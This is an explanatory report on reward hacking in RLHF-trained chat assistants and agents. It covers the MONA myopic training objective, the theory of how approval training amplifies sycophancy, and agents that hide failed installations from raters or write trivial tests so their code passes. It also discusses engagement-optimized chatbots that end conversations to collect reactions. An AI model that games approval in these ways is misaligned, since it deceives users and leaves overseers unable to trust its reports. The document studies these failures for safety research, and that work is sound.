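# What Chat Assistants Trained on Human Ratings Show About Gaming Approval in a Single Step

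## How chat assistants are trained on approval of single replies

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. A model trained only to predict internet text makes a poor assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer. Developers therefore train the model further, and for most of these products' history they have mainly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people called raters compare replies the model has written, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of reply that raters prefer.

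Raters supply approval, the judgement that a reply is good. A reply can earn approval it does not deserve, for instance by flattering the reader or stating a guess as fact. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, deserved or not. When a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, researchers call this reward hacking. They have several years of evidence about it from chat assistants, and that evidence now matters for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running code or opening web pages. One proposal for keeping agents safe is to have an overseer approve each action separately and to give each action credit only for its own approval. Chat assistants were trained in roughly this way, on approval of single replies.

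### From prompt to reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of the procedure. It describes how OpenAI built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3, its general-purpose text predictor. The team hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This first step produced a model that already behaved roughly like an assistant.

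The InstructGPT team then collected several replies to the same prompt, most of them from the starting model, and a rater ranked between four and nine of them. This produced comparisons quickly, because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise choices. The team was following the method of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who had shown raters just two summaries of an internet post and asked which was better.

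Raters are too slow and too expensive to judge every reply that training generates, so the team fitted a second model, the reward model, to their choices. It takes in a prompt x and a reply y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). The fitting rule, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater's choice between two replies depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

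Two replies with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so they affect the score only as far as they affected those choices.

In the last stage the starting model writes replies to some 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score comes with a deduction:

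R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to the reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it. The penalty is 2.3β for a reply that has become ten times likelier and zero for one whose probability has not changed. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty discourages the model from collapsing into a single type of output. They also use it to keep replies close to those the reward model was trained on, because there is little reason to trust its scores elsewhere. The constant β therefore helps set the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes outputs towards higher reward.

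Ouyang and colleagues describe this training setup as a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine where each pull has a single payout. The environment presents a random customer prompt, takes one reply, returns a reward and ends the episode, without a user writing back or anyone finding out whether the advice worked.

Developers now use this recipe for fewer kinds of task. According to Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, verifiable rewards are now standard where a program can do the checking, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the right one or by running tests on code. For open-ended work such as counselling or fiction, developers use either written rubrics that a language model applies or the older type of reward model. The training algorithm has also changed, and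 a common method now samples a group of replies to one prompt (16 in their experiments) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers typically still train on one user-facing reply at a time.

### Myopic training and the MONA objective

Most problems in reinforcement learning last longer than one reply. An agent finds itself in some situation, or state, takes an action, collects a reward and lands in a new state, where the cycle starts again. At step i, ordinary training favours the action that maximizes the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

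r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

E stands for the expected value, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. By this rule a chess sacrifice can be a good move because of the checkmate ten moves later. Myopic training throws away everything after the first term and maximizes only

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

which is the same as setting γ to zero. A chess program that learned this way would have no reason to give up a piece, unless somebody rewarded the sacrifice itself.

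Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build on that exception. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the objective is

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. All the foresight that training instils has to come from rᴬ. The overseer must also give it without observing what the action led to, because an overseer who waits and then rewards whatever worked has rebuilt ordinary reinforcement learning by hand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent would act optimally if rᴬ always equalled the true future value of an action under the best possible play. Nobody has such an overseer, of course. The result mainly shows how much weight the approval has to carry.

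The reason for accepting this restriction depends on a distinction between two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps, at least two of which are needed together, with none of those enough by itself.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the multi-step kind with an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which is scored on those tests. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the overseer gives 1 point to any set of correct tests, however trivial. The program then scores 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. With γ at 1, the ordinary sum of rewards is 1.5 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. Under myopic training, both choices earn 1 point when they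 are made, and the later score does not affect the choice. The team found much the same result in experiments with real models.

In this report, one-step approval gaming means producing an output that wins approval it does not deserve, whether or not the model intends to. One example is sycophancy in chat, where a user states a mistaken belief, the assistant agrees in a single reply, and the rater likes the agreement. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that MONA does not address this. In their formal analysis, the myopic agent loses any incentive to influence later states and rewards, but it keeps an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well.

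They consider this an acceptable trade because single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent. They call the argument pragmatic, and it holds only if designers shrink each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. This condition matters because the size of the step determines whether a hack counts as single-step or multi-step. If the agent above delivered its tests and its program in one message and received one score, the same trick would count as single-step, and myopic training would reward it.

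The MONA paper acknowledges that chat RLHF is already close to its method, because people rate individual responses and training raises those ratings. The paper counts this in RLHF's favour, since it avoids rewarding multi-step hacks. Unlike chat RLHF, MONA can also optimize a reward from the environment, over one step or a limited number of steps, alongside approval. Chat RLHF has no environment reward (the rᴵ term), so approval is the whole reward. MONA's horizon is also adjustable, and extending it to the full length of the task turns the method into ordinary reinforcement learning.

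Another difference, at least as important, seems to be what the approval is about. MONA's overseer estimates how useful an action will be later on, while a chat rater usually just says which reply is better. Farquhar and colleagues cite research that finds foresight in human feedback anyway, and a rater can certainly prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer, but it is doubtful that raters do this reliably. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use this case to argue that they cannot, because a rater who doesn't see how the user responds to the question, and what the assistant then does with the response, has little basis for judging it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, blame rewards for single replies for assistants' common habit of answering an ambiguous request directly when a question would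 have served the user better. If they are right, chat RLHF has often combined myopic optimization with fairly myopic approval, and its record may be somewhat worse than the one a careful MONA overseer would produce.

### How short-sighted chat training really is

The classic pipeline is myopic across the turns of a conversation. Shani and colleagues model single-turn RLHF as a decision problem with a horizon of one and call the approach "myopic reward maximization". The prompt includes earlier turns, so the model can respond to what the user said before. But a reply gets no credit for leading to a better rating two turns later, and in the usual setup it could not, because the conversation in the prompt is fixed text from a dataset. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) points out that, as a side effect, the model trains on histories that an older version of itself wrote, but in use has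 to continue from its own earlier replies.

One production experiment appears to show this short-sightedness directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models whose reward included the predicted chance that a user would leave a "Love" reaction on the message. In a live test, the most heavily optimized version collected 28% more of these reactions than the baseline, but it also began to end conversations for no good reason. This is probably because a warm goodbye attracts "Love" reactions, and a reward for one message does not count the reactions that later turns might have received. An objective that added up reactions over the whole conversation would have been lower when those turns were lost.

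A reply is one step for the reward, but the model generates it in hundreds of steps, one token at a time. Stiennon and colleagues treat every token as a time step, give a reward only for the finished summary and set the discount factor γ to 1, so the reward counts in full toward the first word as well as the last. This training can therefore teach a model to write an opening sentence that makes a weak argument three paragraphs later sound authoritative. Modern assistants also write out reasoning before they answer, and the credit seems to extend to that reasoning. Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing model with a reward model that scored only the finished stories, yet the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

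Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. By this definition, a chat reply is one step regardless of length. Replies have become very long, and myopia guarantees less as the step grows.

Myopic training also doesn't guarantee a myopic model, and Farquhar and colleagues claim only that it removes the incentive for non-myopic behavior. Language models learn to predict one token at a time but still write coherent paragraphs, because the human text they learned from was coherent. A chat model might steer a conversation over several turns for a similar reason, even if RLHF never rewarded it for doing so.

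Some developers have deliberately returned to training over a longer horizon. Shani and colleagues collect preferences between two entire conversations, because an action can look bad by itself and still be part of a good plan, as when a seller opens with a price that is too high. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, their multi-turn methods clearly beat single-turn ones. Wu and colleagues score each reply by having another model play the user for the next few turns and rating the resulting conversation. In a study with 201 participants, their assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, which explains the commercial appeal. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses a longer horizon for customer conversations, and gives a reward only when, say, the customer buys something. The horizons in use are still short. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective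 Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) reports the best results from looking two turns ahead, because simulating more turns added noise.

All of these methods give up what MONA is meant to protect. Farquhar and colleagues place simulating outcomes with the AI itself near the unsafe end of their ranking of ways to construct approval, with incentives close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Training over a longer horizon also does not prevent the gaming seen with single replies. Baldo and colleagues let a counselling model hold up to four turns with a simulated patient and rewarded it for the average score of its replies. The reward model's score kept rising while quality fell, and several of the tricks, such as asking many questions in a row, had also appeared in single-reply training.

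A company can also lengthen the horizon without changing the reward, by choosing between models according to how users behave over days or weeks. The best-documented case is Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes single-turn training, which kept the conversation history fixed and optimized only the final response. A separate model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and its predictions helped to select training data. Meta then tested each new version for seven days on random groups of users and judged it by how many people engaged with the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions launched after July 2024 improved on the baseline, by as much as 19.4% for depth of engagement. An earlier paper on the chatbot platform Chai, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World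 Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), describes a similar approach, with reward models that predicted whether a user would continue or ask for a different reply, and a thirty-day test of how many users stayed.

This kind of selection can preserve a habit that brings users back days later, even though the reward for a single reply never counted return visits. Each candidate model gets one verdict per week, while training scores every reply, so selection probably shapes behaviour much less than the reward does, though its effects accumulate over fifteen generations. Results from laboratory experiments that run the classic pipeline can fairly be read as effects of myopic training on approval. For commercial products, that description fits the reward better than it fits the company's whole process for developing and choosing models.

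### True quality, human approval and the reward model's score

"Approval" has so far covered both what raters think and what the reward model computes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first is true quality, such as whether an answer is correct, which in practice several experts have to establish without a time limit. The second is human approval, which is an individual evaluator's judgment, usually made in a hurry. The third is the reward model's score, an inexpensive automatic substitute for human approval and the only one of the three that training maximizes.

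Raters' choices can differ from what users and developers want, and the reward model can mispredict those choices. InstructGPT had both problems from the start. The raters had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted. During training, the team told them to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, Ouyang and colleagues explain, that was what the team really cared about. Two raters agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the raters it had learned from about 72% of the time, so on ordinary replies it did roughly as well as a second rater would have.

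Problems start when training pushes a model toward unusual replies. Baldo and colleagues trained on a reward model alone for 200 steps. The reward score climbed throughout, while performance on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Language models grade that benchmark, so it is also a stand-in for quality, but the decline appeared with three different graders. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. In a parallel run on fiction, nearly every story contained "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

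Any reader of a dozen such stories would notice. Fooling the reward model differs from fooling a person mainly because people can see the first kind of failure and throw the output away. Wen and colleagues add that fooling the reward model is also easier to learn. Training exposes the model directly to the reward model's score thousands of times, but never to the judgement of the people who will later evaluate it. To mislead those people, the model has to learn tricks that work on them as well as on the reward model. Some tricks will, because the reward model learned from human choices and so inherits human weaknesses. If raters fall for confident rhetoric, their reward model will probably score it highly, and a model that learns to produce it will score well with both. Wen and colleagues found that hurried evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF.

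The remedies also differ. When only the reward model is wrong, fresh human judgements expose the error and can help correct it. At Meta, the twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons scored by the reward model on user traffic, above the usual 50 to 65%, but depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. Correction does not always last. Baldo and colleagues had 30,000 comparisons, added about 15,000 aimed at the tricks they had found, and retrained the reward model, but the policy then learned mostly different tricks.

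When raters are wrong, more ratings of the same kind only confirm the mistake. The usual check of comparing the score with human approval also fails, because the two rise together. This limits what some of the best-known experiments can show. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes one by Gao and colleagues, in which a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for the human annotators. As training moves the model away from its starting point, the gold score rises and then declines. The experiment measures how far a reward model can drift from its source of approval, but not how far that source is from the truth, because the gold model is treated as correct by definition. Wen and colleagues could measure the gap between approval and truth only because they chose reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known answers, which most requests to a chat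 assistant don't have.

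## When training on approval should make replies worse: the theory

Theory can show when training on approval should make a particular flaw more common, even where nobody can check the answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the case where a user signals a false belief and the assistant endorses it instead of correcting it. They first take the reward as given and ask how training on it changes the mix of replies, then trace the reward back to the raters' choices.

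### How training reweights the replies a model already gives

Shapira and colleagues start from the standard objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a model were free to adopt any mix of replies to a prompt, exactly one mix would maximize that objective:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. Z(x) is the average of exp(β · r) over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. β is the optimization pressure. It is the reciprocal of the penalty constant in the InstructGPT formula, which researchers also write as β, so a larger β here means a weaker penalty. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two extremes. At β = 0 the model stays the same, and as β grows without limit the model gives only the highest-scoring of the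 replies it could already produce.

Now let g mark a flaw, so that g is 1 for a reply that has it and 0 for a reply that does not. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in how often the flaw occurs:

share after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

The covariance is computed over the starting model's own replies. Training makes a flaw more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that flawed replies have a higher average weight than sound ones. The flaw can be anything a reader could mark as present or absent, such as false confidence or padding.

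Suppose a user states a false claim and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that every agreeing reply scores 1.0, every correction scores 0.5, and β is 2. Agreement then has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and correction a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 0.30 × 7.39 ≈ 2.22 for agreement and 0.70 × 2.72 ≈ 1.90 for correction. The total is 4.12, so training raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 2.22 / 4.12, or about 54%.

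This result depends on the reward gap, which is the average reward of replies with the flaw minus the average reward of replies without it. If all replies within each group have the same reward, training multiplies the odds of the flaw by e^(β × gap), or about 2.72 in the example.

The share of flawed replies before training, p, also matters. Corollary 2 shows that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a model that starts at 30% and about 0.01 for one that starts at 1%. With the same rewards and β, the model that starts at 1% ends at only about 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes.

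That protection holds only while the pressure stays moderate. At β = 10 the odds grow by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, and the same model's agreement rises from 1% to 60%. Repeated training could have the same effect if each round starts from the model the previous round produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds are equivalent to one round with k times the pressure. Five rounds at β = 2 would therefore take agreement from 1% to 2.7%, 7%, 17%, 36% and finally 60%. In that paper's experiments, however, repeated rounds achieved clearly higher true reward than simply weakening the penalty did. The theoretical equivalence cannot explain this, so the calculation may overstate the danger.

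The example also gave every reply in a group the same score. When scores vary, the condition compares average weights, and because the weights are exponential, a few very high scores can dominate the average. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing replies score 0 in 95% of cases and 3 in the other 5%, perhaps because a few are unusually charming. Agreeing replies then average only 0.15. Starting from 30%, agreement falls to 24% at β = 1 but rises to 55% at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few outstanding corrections eventually reverse a rise in agreement. Their Theorem 2 links the direction of change to the average reward gap only when the pressure is weak, so a developer who looked only at average scores could predict the wrong direction.

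### How the raters' bias gets into the reward

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the difference between two of the reward model's scores equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, log[P / (1 − P)]. A 60% preference gives 0.41, and a 99% preference gives 4.6. Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and average the log-odds over all such pairs:

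B(x) = average of log[P(raters prefer the agreeing reply) / P(raters prefer the correction)]

Theorem 4 shows that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, B is positive whenever the reward gap is positive, and its proof shows that B equals the reward gap. Comparisons between two agreeing replies, or between two corrections, help rank replies within a group but contribute nothing to the gap between the groups.

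B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are mildly supportive and beat a correction with probability 0.6, while the tenth is absurd and wins with probability 0.01. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for each of the nine mild replies and −4.60 for the absurd one, which average to −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

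This offers little reassurance in practice, because Theorem 4 concerns the average gap, which determines the direction of change only under weak pressure. Stronger training soon removes the absurd replies, and the supportive ones that remain score higher than the corrections. In this example, agreement starts to rise once β passes about 0.1, and at β = 2 it has risen from 30% to 46%. A modest majority for agreement can therefore do harm even when B is negative.

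Real choices never fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, and Theorem 5 allows for this. Suppose every probability on mixed pairs lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the reward model's predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average. The theorem then guarantees a positive reward gap only if B exceeds 0.56. If agreement wins every pair by the same margin, it has to win about 64% of the time to reach that level. Without such a guarantee, the gap can be negative even when B is positive. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four replies and inconsistent preferences in which B is 0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

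Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour replies that agree with the user. A rater may find the agreeing reply kinder, or may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions contribute much, the bias should be stronger when people rate replies to their own questions than when hired raters judge prompts somebody else wrote. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it. Either way, the bias favours whatever the user believes. Balancing the dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides of a dispute would not cancel it, because the reward model could learn to favour agreement with each side.

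Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop the amplification. The developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the first example, the amount is 0.5 points, and agreement then stays at 30%. But the developer needs an automatic detector for such agreement, and training would also push the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

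### Picking the best of several samples

Developers can apply optimization pressure without any further training by drawing N replies from the starting model and returning the one with the highest reward. For this method, known as best-of-N, Theorem 3 gives

share after selection − share before = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the fraction of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. Selection makes a flaw more common when flawed replies rank high, and as N grows the top of the ranking matters more and more. The training formula describes an ideal end point, whereas this one describes the sampling procedure exactly.

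Best-of-N depends only on how replies rank, so it amplifies a small but consistent reward gap more than training does. In the first example every agreeing reply outscores every correction, so best-of-N returns an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the N samples agrees. If 30% of the starting model's replies agree, the share rises to 51% with two samples, 76% with four and 99.7% with sixteen. These figures would be the same if agreeing replies led by only a hundredth of a point. If 1% agree at the start, sixteen samples raise the share to 15%. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the method returns only replies the starting model has produced, so finding a rare exploit depends on how rare it is and how many samples the developer draws.

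Shapira and colleagues tried this with a public reward model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the model scored it higher on average, and less common on the others.

### What the derivation leaves out

The training results assume that the reward model has unlimited data and can fit any scores, and that the policy (the model's rule for choosing replies) reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems meet neither assumption. Reward models learn from finite comparisons, training has a limited budget, and the resulting errors can interact with other kinds of reward hacking and change the predicted effects.

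There is still some reason to trust the formula's general direction. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model's shortfall on the training objective is proportional to its KL divergence, a standard measure of distance, from the ideal mix. A model that is still improving on the objective is therefore getting closer to that mix, although any single flaw can temporarily move away from its level in the mix.

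A more serious problem is that the formula treats every prompt separately, while a real model uses one network for all of them. A network that learns to agree with users on questions where its answers were uncertain may start to agree on questions it would have answered correctly. The reassuring result for the model that starts at 1% doesn't account for this spillover, so it is probably the least reliable prediction.

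Some developers have also dropped the penalty that holds the model near its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that recent large-scale training for long reasoning works without it. The paper also argues that the penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but doesn't fix the reward. Without the penalty, a fully optimized model would give the highest-scoring reply, however rare that reply was at the start. The main protection is that training stops before the model gets there.

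### Raters who see only part of what happened

The problems described so far come from raters who prefer the wrong reply. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that raters who want the right outcome can cause similar problems if they see only part of what happened. In the paper's model, the rater uses the visible evidence to form a belief about the rest, then rates according to the expected value under that belief. Training then maximizes how good the outcome looks to the rater.

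The rater can err in either direction. The overestimation error is the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, each in comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy raises the average overestimation error and looks better to the rater.
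- Overjustification: the policy lowers the average underestimation error, but its true value is also lower.

Their Theorem 4.5 states that if training on the rater's approval settles on a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the rater, then the trained policy shows at least one of the two. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. This difference must be larger for the trained policy, which looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so it must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses the same result for agents whose evaluators have no time to read the full record of a task. An inferior agent can rank first only if evaluation errors favour it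 by more than its shortfall in true value.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author, explained both failures to Filan with childhood memories of cleaning the house. Deceptive inflation was like sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification was like detouring through the living room with the broom so that his parents, who were trying to watch television, would see him working. Emmons also said that the definition deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the agent. It is enough that trial and error leads to behaviour that gives people false beliefs and wins their approval.

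Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs a graphics driver and then a second piece of software, while the rater sees only a log. The driver alone is worth 1 point. The total is 11 if the second installation works and −4 if it visibly fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worse than a visible one, say −5 in total. Suppose the second installation works half the time. Installing openly is then worth 3.5 on average, and the rater estimates the same value. Suppressing errors is worth only 3.0.

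After a hidden failure, however, the log shows a working driver and then nothing, which could also mean that the agent never tried the second installation. A rater who considers the two explanations equally likely values the silence at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 for an honest failure. Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 points, and training on approval selects it. With these numbers, training stops selecting it only when a rater who sees silence is more than 83% sure that the agent has hidden a failure.

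In the example of overjustification, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log, which the rater dislikes reading. The figures below assume that the installation works half the time and that, when it does, using the long log subtracts one point. "Trust" is the rater's belief that the agent has done the job when the log shows nothing.

| The agent's choice | True value | How it looks at 10% trust | How it looks at 90% trust |
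|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Training on a distrustful rater's approval produces an agent that shows the long log, which is overjustification. With a trusting rater, the agent skips the installation and still gets credit for it, which is deceptive inflation. No level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because skipping it leaves the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

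Overjustification is the milder problem, and people may sometimes want it. Filan suggested that it is a drawback of being reasonably suspicious, and Emmons agreed. Both problems would disappear if the rater's estimates always matched the truth, but Emmons added that even a perfect reasoner may lack the evidence for that. Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the rater's beliefs during training, which recovered the best policy in three of four toy cases. The correction requires knowing those beliefs, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) concedes that nobody can model them exactly.

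A chat rater usually sees the entire reply but often cannot tell whether it is true. To fit this case into the theorem's framework, one has to treat the truth of the claim as the hidden part of the world and the reply as the visible part. This stretches the theory somewhat, since Lang and colleagues explicitly leave out the problem of an AI that tells people about the results of its own actions. Emmons said that limited reasoning was part of the motivation for the work, though the paper has no specific result on it. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the misalignment arises more generally, whenever raters are very uncertain about what they perceive or what will happen next.

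### What myopic training removes and what it leaves

Myopic training does not address either source of trouble, and Farquhar and colleagues prove a result that shows why. They draw a diagram in which arrows represent cause and effect and run from an action to the situation it produces, from each situation to the next, and from each situation to its reward. An agent has a "control incentive" on a quantity if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to a reward that counts in its training.

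In ordinary reinforcement learning such chains run to the end of the task:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The action taken at step i therefore has a control incentive on every later situation and every later reward. Under the MONA objective only two chains remain:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ

It follows directly that the agent has a control incentive on the immediate situation, the immediate reward from the environment and the overseer's present approval, but not on anything later (Theorem 3.1).

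A control incentive on approval is not bad in itself, since doing good work also influences approval. The theorem shows only that an agent can gain by influencing approval, whether or not it deserves that approval. Whether training favours deserved or undeserved approval depends on the covariance that Shapira and colleagues describe and on the rater's errors.

The theorem no longer holds if approval reflects what happened after the action, because the diagram then gains new chains through later situations. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. Even without an incentive to set up a longer hack, the agent may do so by chance with an action that looks good by itself, and can then exploit the opportunity with its next action. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches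 for such hacks.

### From replies to actions

The reweighting result carries over to agents almost unchanged, because the algebra doesn't depend on x being a prompt or y being text. Shapira and colleagues allow the prompt to be a whole dialogue, and some of their proofs explicitly allow continuous actions as replies. One can read x as the situation an agent faces and y as its next action, provided that training credits each action only with its own reward and applies the penalty to each action separately. If the agent also receives a reward from the environment, the exponent contains the sum of the two rewards. An environment reward that is half a point lower for a flawed action can then cancel an approval bias of half a point in that action's favour.

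The result for agents is narrower in one respect, because it gives the frequency of a flawed action in a particular situation, while an agent's actions also determine which situations come next. Small changes can add up over a long task. If each of 50 actions had a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, about 40% of tasks would contain at least one flawed action. At 2.7% per action, about 74% would. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, so these numbers show only how quickly a small shift can matter.

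The mixed-pair condition applies if the overseer compares two possible actions in the same situation and the developer fits a reward model to the choices in the usual way. If the overseer scores each action instead, there are no log-odds to average, and a bias enters directly as a difference in average scores. The reweighting formula is the same whether the scores come from a person or an AI judge, so replacing people with AI judges helps only if the judges have less of the bias.

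Lang and colleagues wrote their theorem for agents whose raters judge whole sequences of events. Its arithmetic uses only a true value and an apparent value, so it also works for a single action if the true value includes what the action leads to later. It still applies only if training maximizes the apparent value. Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF does this when the same events always produce the same evidence and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

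Under MONA, the overseer by design judges an action without seeing its results. Approval therefore depends on a forecast of those results, and an action can gain approval by making the forecast too optimistic. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain its action before the overseer decides, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

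## What raters and reward models prefer: studies of preference data

According to the theory, the direction of change depends largely on which reply raters choose when one agrees with a false belief and another corrects it. Researchers can check this directly in the large sets of rater comparisons that developers have published. They can also give a trained reward model both kinds of reply and see which scores higher.

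### What predicts a rater's choice

The usual starting point is the analysis by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 then compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more polite and closer to the user's beliefs. A feature φ was +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were level. The team fitted a weight α to each feature:

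P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley–Terry rule with a weighted list of readable features in place of the reward gap. It correctly predicted 71.3% of a separate set of choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72% correctly, so the list seems to leave out little that a reward model could have used.

No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, even in checks that left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

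An effect of six percentage points would be enough to matter. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, and if that gap held for false beliefs, training at β = 2 would raise agreement from 30% to 41%. We can't tell from this analysis whether it holds for false beliefs, because GPT-4 judged which reply "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user. That includes agreeing with a mistaken user, agreeing with a user who is right, and following a preference, such as a request for a vegetarian recipe. The regression controls for truthfulness, though only as GPT-4 judged it, and gives all three kinds of agreement the same weight.

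### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A language model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) labelled each claim, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It also rated each reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, the model matched the majority label of three of the authors 92% of the time.

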